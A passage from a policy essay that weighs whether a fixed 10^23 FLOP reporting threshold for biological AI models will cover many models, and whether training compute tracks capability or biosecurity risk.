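and no known biological model would be over it. At 2.1 times a year it would stand at 9.3 × 10^23 and cover three: Evo 2 40B, EDEN 28B and ESM3 98B. Heim and Koessler also give a reason to move thresholds the other way, since better methods let developers get the same ability from less compute.

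The case would become much stronger if several university groups reported runs on a hundred or more chips, or if the price of renting chips fell back sharply. If the count reached 15 or more by the end of 2027, and many of the developers had never trained a large model before, that would be hard to explain in any other way.

### The case that it will keep covering a handful

The record since 2024 supports this expectation. Six models have crossed the line in almost four years, few enough for one official to read every report carefully. At the present pace the total would be only about ten by late 2028, so the threshold doesn't need to move.

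The causes of the slow growth also look likely to last. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on biological and nuclear risks, calls data "a critical bottleneck" in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). Most large collections still come from scientific projects whose organizers choose samples to answer their own questions, not to improve a model, and more money for chips would not change that. Rising hardware rents also slow growth, because biologists now bid against companies with far larger revenues.

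Developers who train at this scale can argue that their models are still improving. EvolutionaryScale found predictable gains for ESM C, and *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* reports that EDEN's performance followed a power law across three orders of magnitude in parameters and data. Under a power law, each tenfold increase brings the same proportional improvement, so the curve has no clear stopping point. But the same study found that data quality and diversity mattered just as much as model size, which makes an expensive run on familiar sequences less attractive.

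More seriously, the public count may miss some models. NTI expects gaps in data to widen the divide between open and proprietary models. Basecamp Research shows how that could happen. It collected its own DNA data and trained one of the two largest known models on it. A drug company with private data could do the same without announcing it. The public list could then stay at a handful of models while the number covered by a reporting rule kept growing.

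Cloud providers' records or mandatory reports could resolve this. Outsiders have neither, but they can track the largest publicly listed training runs. If the largest known run is still below 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2027, and no more than ten models are above 10^23 FLOP, growth has stayed slow. A single run of 10^25 FLOP, along with several smaller models from the same family, would be enough to put that in doubt.

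### The case that the count says little about capability or risk

How many models a fixed 10^23 FLOP line covers matters little if compute doesn't predict what a biological model can do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists among its main findings on science that "smaller models are outperforming larger ones" in molecular biology. Its examples are MSAPairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters that beat the previous leaders on ProteinGym, and GPN-Star, a genome model with 200 million parameters that beat one with 40 billion.

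New designs can further weaken the link between training compute and ability. The *dnaHNet* paper reports that its model predicted the effects of mutations on proteins better than other models trained with similar amounts of compute. The developers tested their own model, but if the result holds up, a fixed FLOP threshold corresponds to more ability each year. Training after the main run has a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a general-purpose model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times. If the upper figure applied to biology, a model trained with 5 × 10^21 FLOP could match one trained with 10^23.

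A model's risk depends on its purpose as well as its capability. Epoch AI's survey includes 38 models trained on GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Most models in the survey have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, so most of the 38 are probably far below 10^23 FLOP. But a small model that predicts how a virus might escape immunity is a more obvious concern than a large one that designs industrial enzymes. A large model may also be less risky because of what was left out of its training data. Evo 2 40B is the largest known run, but its developers removed the most dangerous data.

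Epoch AI noted that, in addition to its compute threshold, the executive order told agencies to review the security of their own data, including whether someone could use it to train AI systems that help with biological or other weapons. A rule based on training data could cover small models that fall below a compute threshold, although outsiders would find it harder to check.

The strongest objection to these comparisons is that they rely heavily on predicting the effects of mutations, the task where large models do worst. The largest ESM3 was clearly better than the smaller versions at protein design, which is closer to what worries biosecurity experts. Hopkins argues that language models may help more people attempt an attack, while biological models could make the worst attacks more harmful. If so, it makes sense to look first at the few developers at the top of the compute list.

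But Hopkins also notes that one narrow model's output can serve as another's input. For example, a model that writes viral genomes could supply them to one that predicts how harmful they are. Neither model would have to be large, and a threshold applied to each model separately would miss the pair.

Researchers could test this directly by giving models of the same family, trained with 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, a safe stand-in for a dangerous task, such as redesigning a harmless virus. If success rose steeply near 10^23, as ESM3's design scores did between its middle and largest versions, the count would be worth following as a rough warning. If a model with a hundredth of the compute did about as well after training on the right data, regulators would do better to track the data.
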